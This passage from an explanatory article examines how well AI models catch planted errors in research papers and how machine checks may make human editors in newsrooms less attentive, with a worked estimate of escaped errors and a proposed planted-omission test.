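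However, simple software can't replace most of a reviewer's work. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes a scientific database in which one specialist enters findings from a paper and another reviews the entry. In entries from 97 papers, the reviewers found 192 problems. Only 16 were typos or duplicates that basic software could catch, while 74 were omissions by the first specialist.

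The human-likeness score that Red Ventures planned for its AI articles would not have helped with CNET's factual errors, because a text can sound human and still give the wrong interest on a car loan. According to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*, the company also planned a quality score, which could have helped only if it tested the text's claims.

### How well AI finds planted errors

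Language models can look for harder errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The models found the first set of errors so easily that he had to make harder ones, partly by deleting important information. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

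The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, one paper no longer stated that the researchers had reported all their measures.

Different systems found partly different errors, which is why combining them helped so much. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a newsroom that wants a second machine check should use a different model.

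The general models were cheap to test. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, or four cents for each planted error it caught. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper, but some of the 57 errors it caught were ones the other systems had missed.

A person still has to read the results. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and up to 441 did not concern a planted error. Some of those may have pointed out real flaws in the original papers and others may have been false alarms, but Litvak did not measure this. At a minute each, they would take someone about 44 minutes per paper. The 11 systems he ranked made 3,641 comments in total, so combining the systems to catch 93 errors could leave a reviewer with hundreds of comments on every paper, many of them duplicates.

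The numbers are approximate because an AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of the results. The planted errors may also differ from those in real papers. He ran the models between March and June 2026, and stronger models released since then would probably catch more. Teo and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to detect contradictions far from a paper's main claims. They may also miss small errors in news articles, such as a wrong date near the end.

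### Whether the human still looks

A machine check may give the person who reviews after it another reason not to look. In the breast-screening study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers missed 29% of a set of cancers when they worked without AI, and 61% of the same cancers when they used an AI tool that had failed to mark them.

Even an effect that large doesn't necessarily make the machine check harmful. Suppose a newsroom's editors miss 29% of errors when they work alone. A machine then removes a share f of the errors before the editors see the draft, and the editors relax so much that they miss 61% of the rest. The share of errors that escapes is

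(1 − f) × 0.61

Fewer than 29% of the errors escape as long as the machine removes more than about 52% of them. If it removes 71%, as the best system did in the psychology test, about 18% escape instead of 29%, so readers are better off overall even with less attentive editors.

They are worse off for any kind of error the machine never catches. In this example, the share of those errors that goes unnoticed rises from 29% to 61%. The psychology test suggests that many of these errors would be omissions, which are also among the hardest for people to notice. A newsroom could therefore publish fewer wrong figures but more articles that leave out something important.

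How a tool presents its results probably affects how journalists check the text. Software that highlights doubtful sentences lets them skip the rest, whereas a filter like VG's leaves no marks to show them what to skip. But the filter also makes the remaining errors rarer, and journalists who know about it may trust whatever gets through.

An editor could avoid some of this by finishing their own check before seeing the machine's comments. That takes longer than checking only the highlighted sentences, so the newsroom could reserve it for court reports or financial advice, where a missing fact can do the most harm.

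A newsroom can test whether it needs such a rule by planting errors. It could delete an important fact from each of 100 drafts and have editors check half of them with the machine running and half without it. If they caught 30 of 50 omissions without the machine and only 15 of 50 with it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and would indicate that the editors had stopped looking for what the machine can't detect. The EDPS recommends that institutions periodically run a similar test on officials, checking the decisions they make without the automated system's help.
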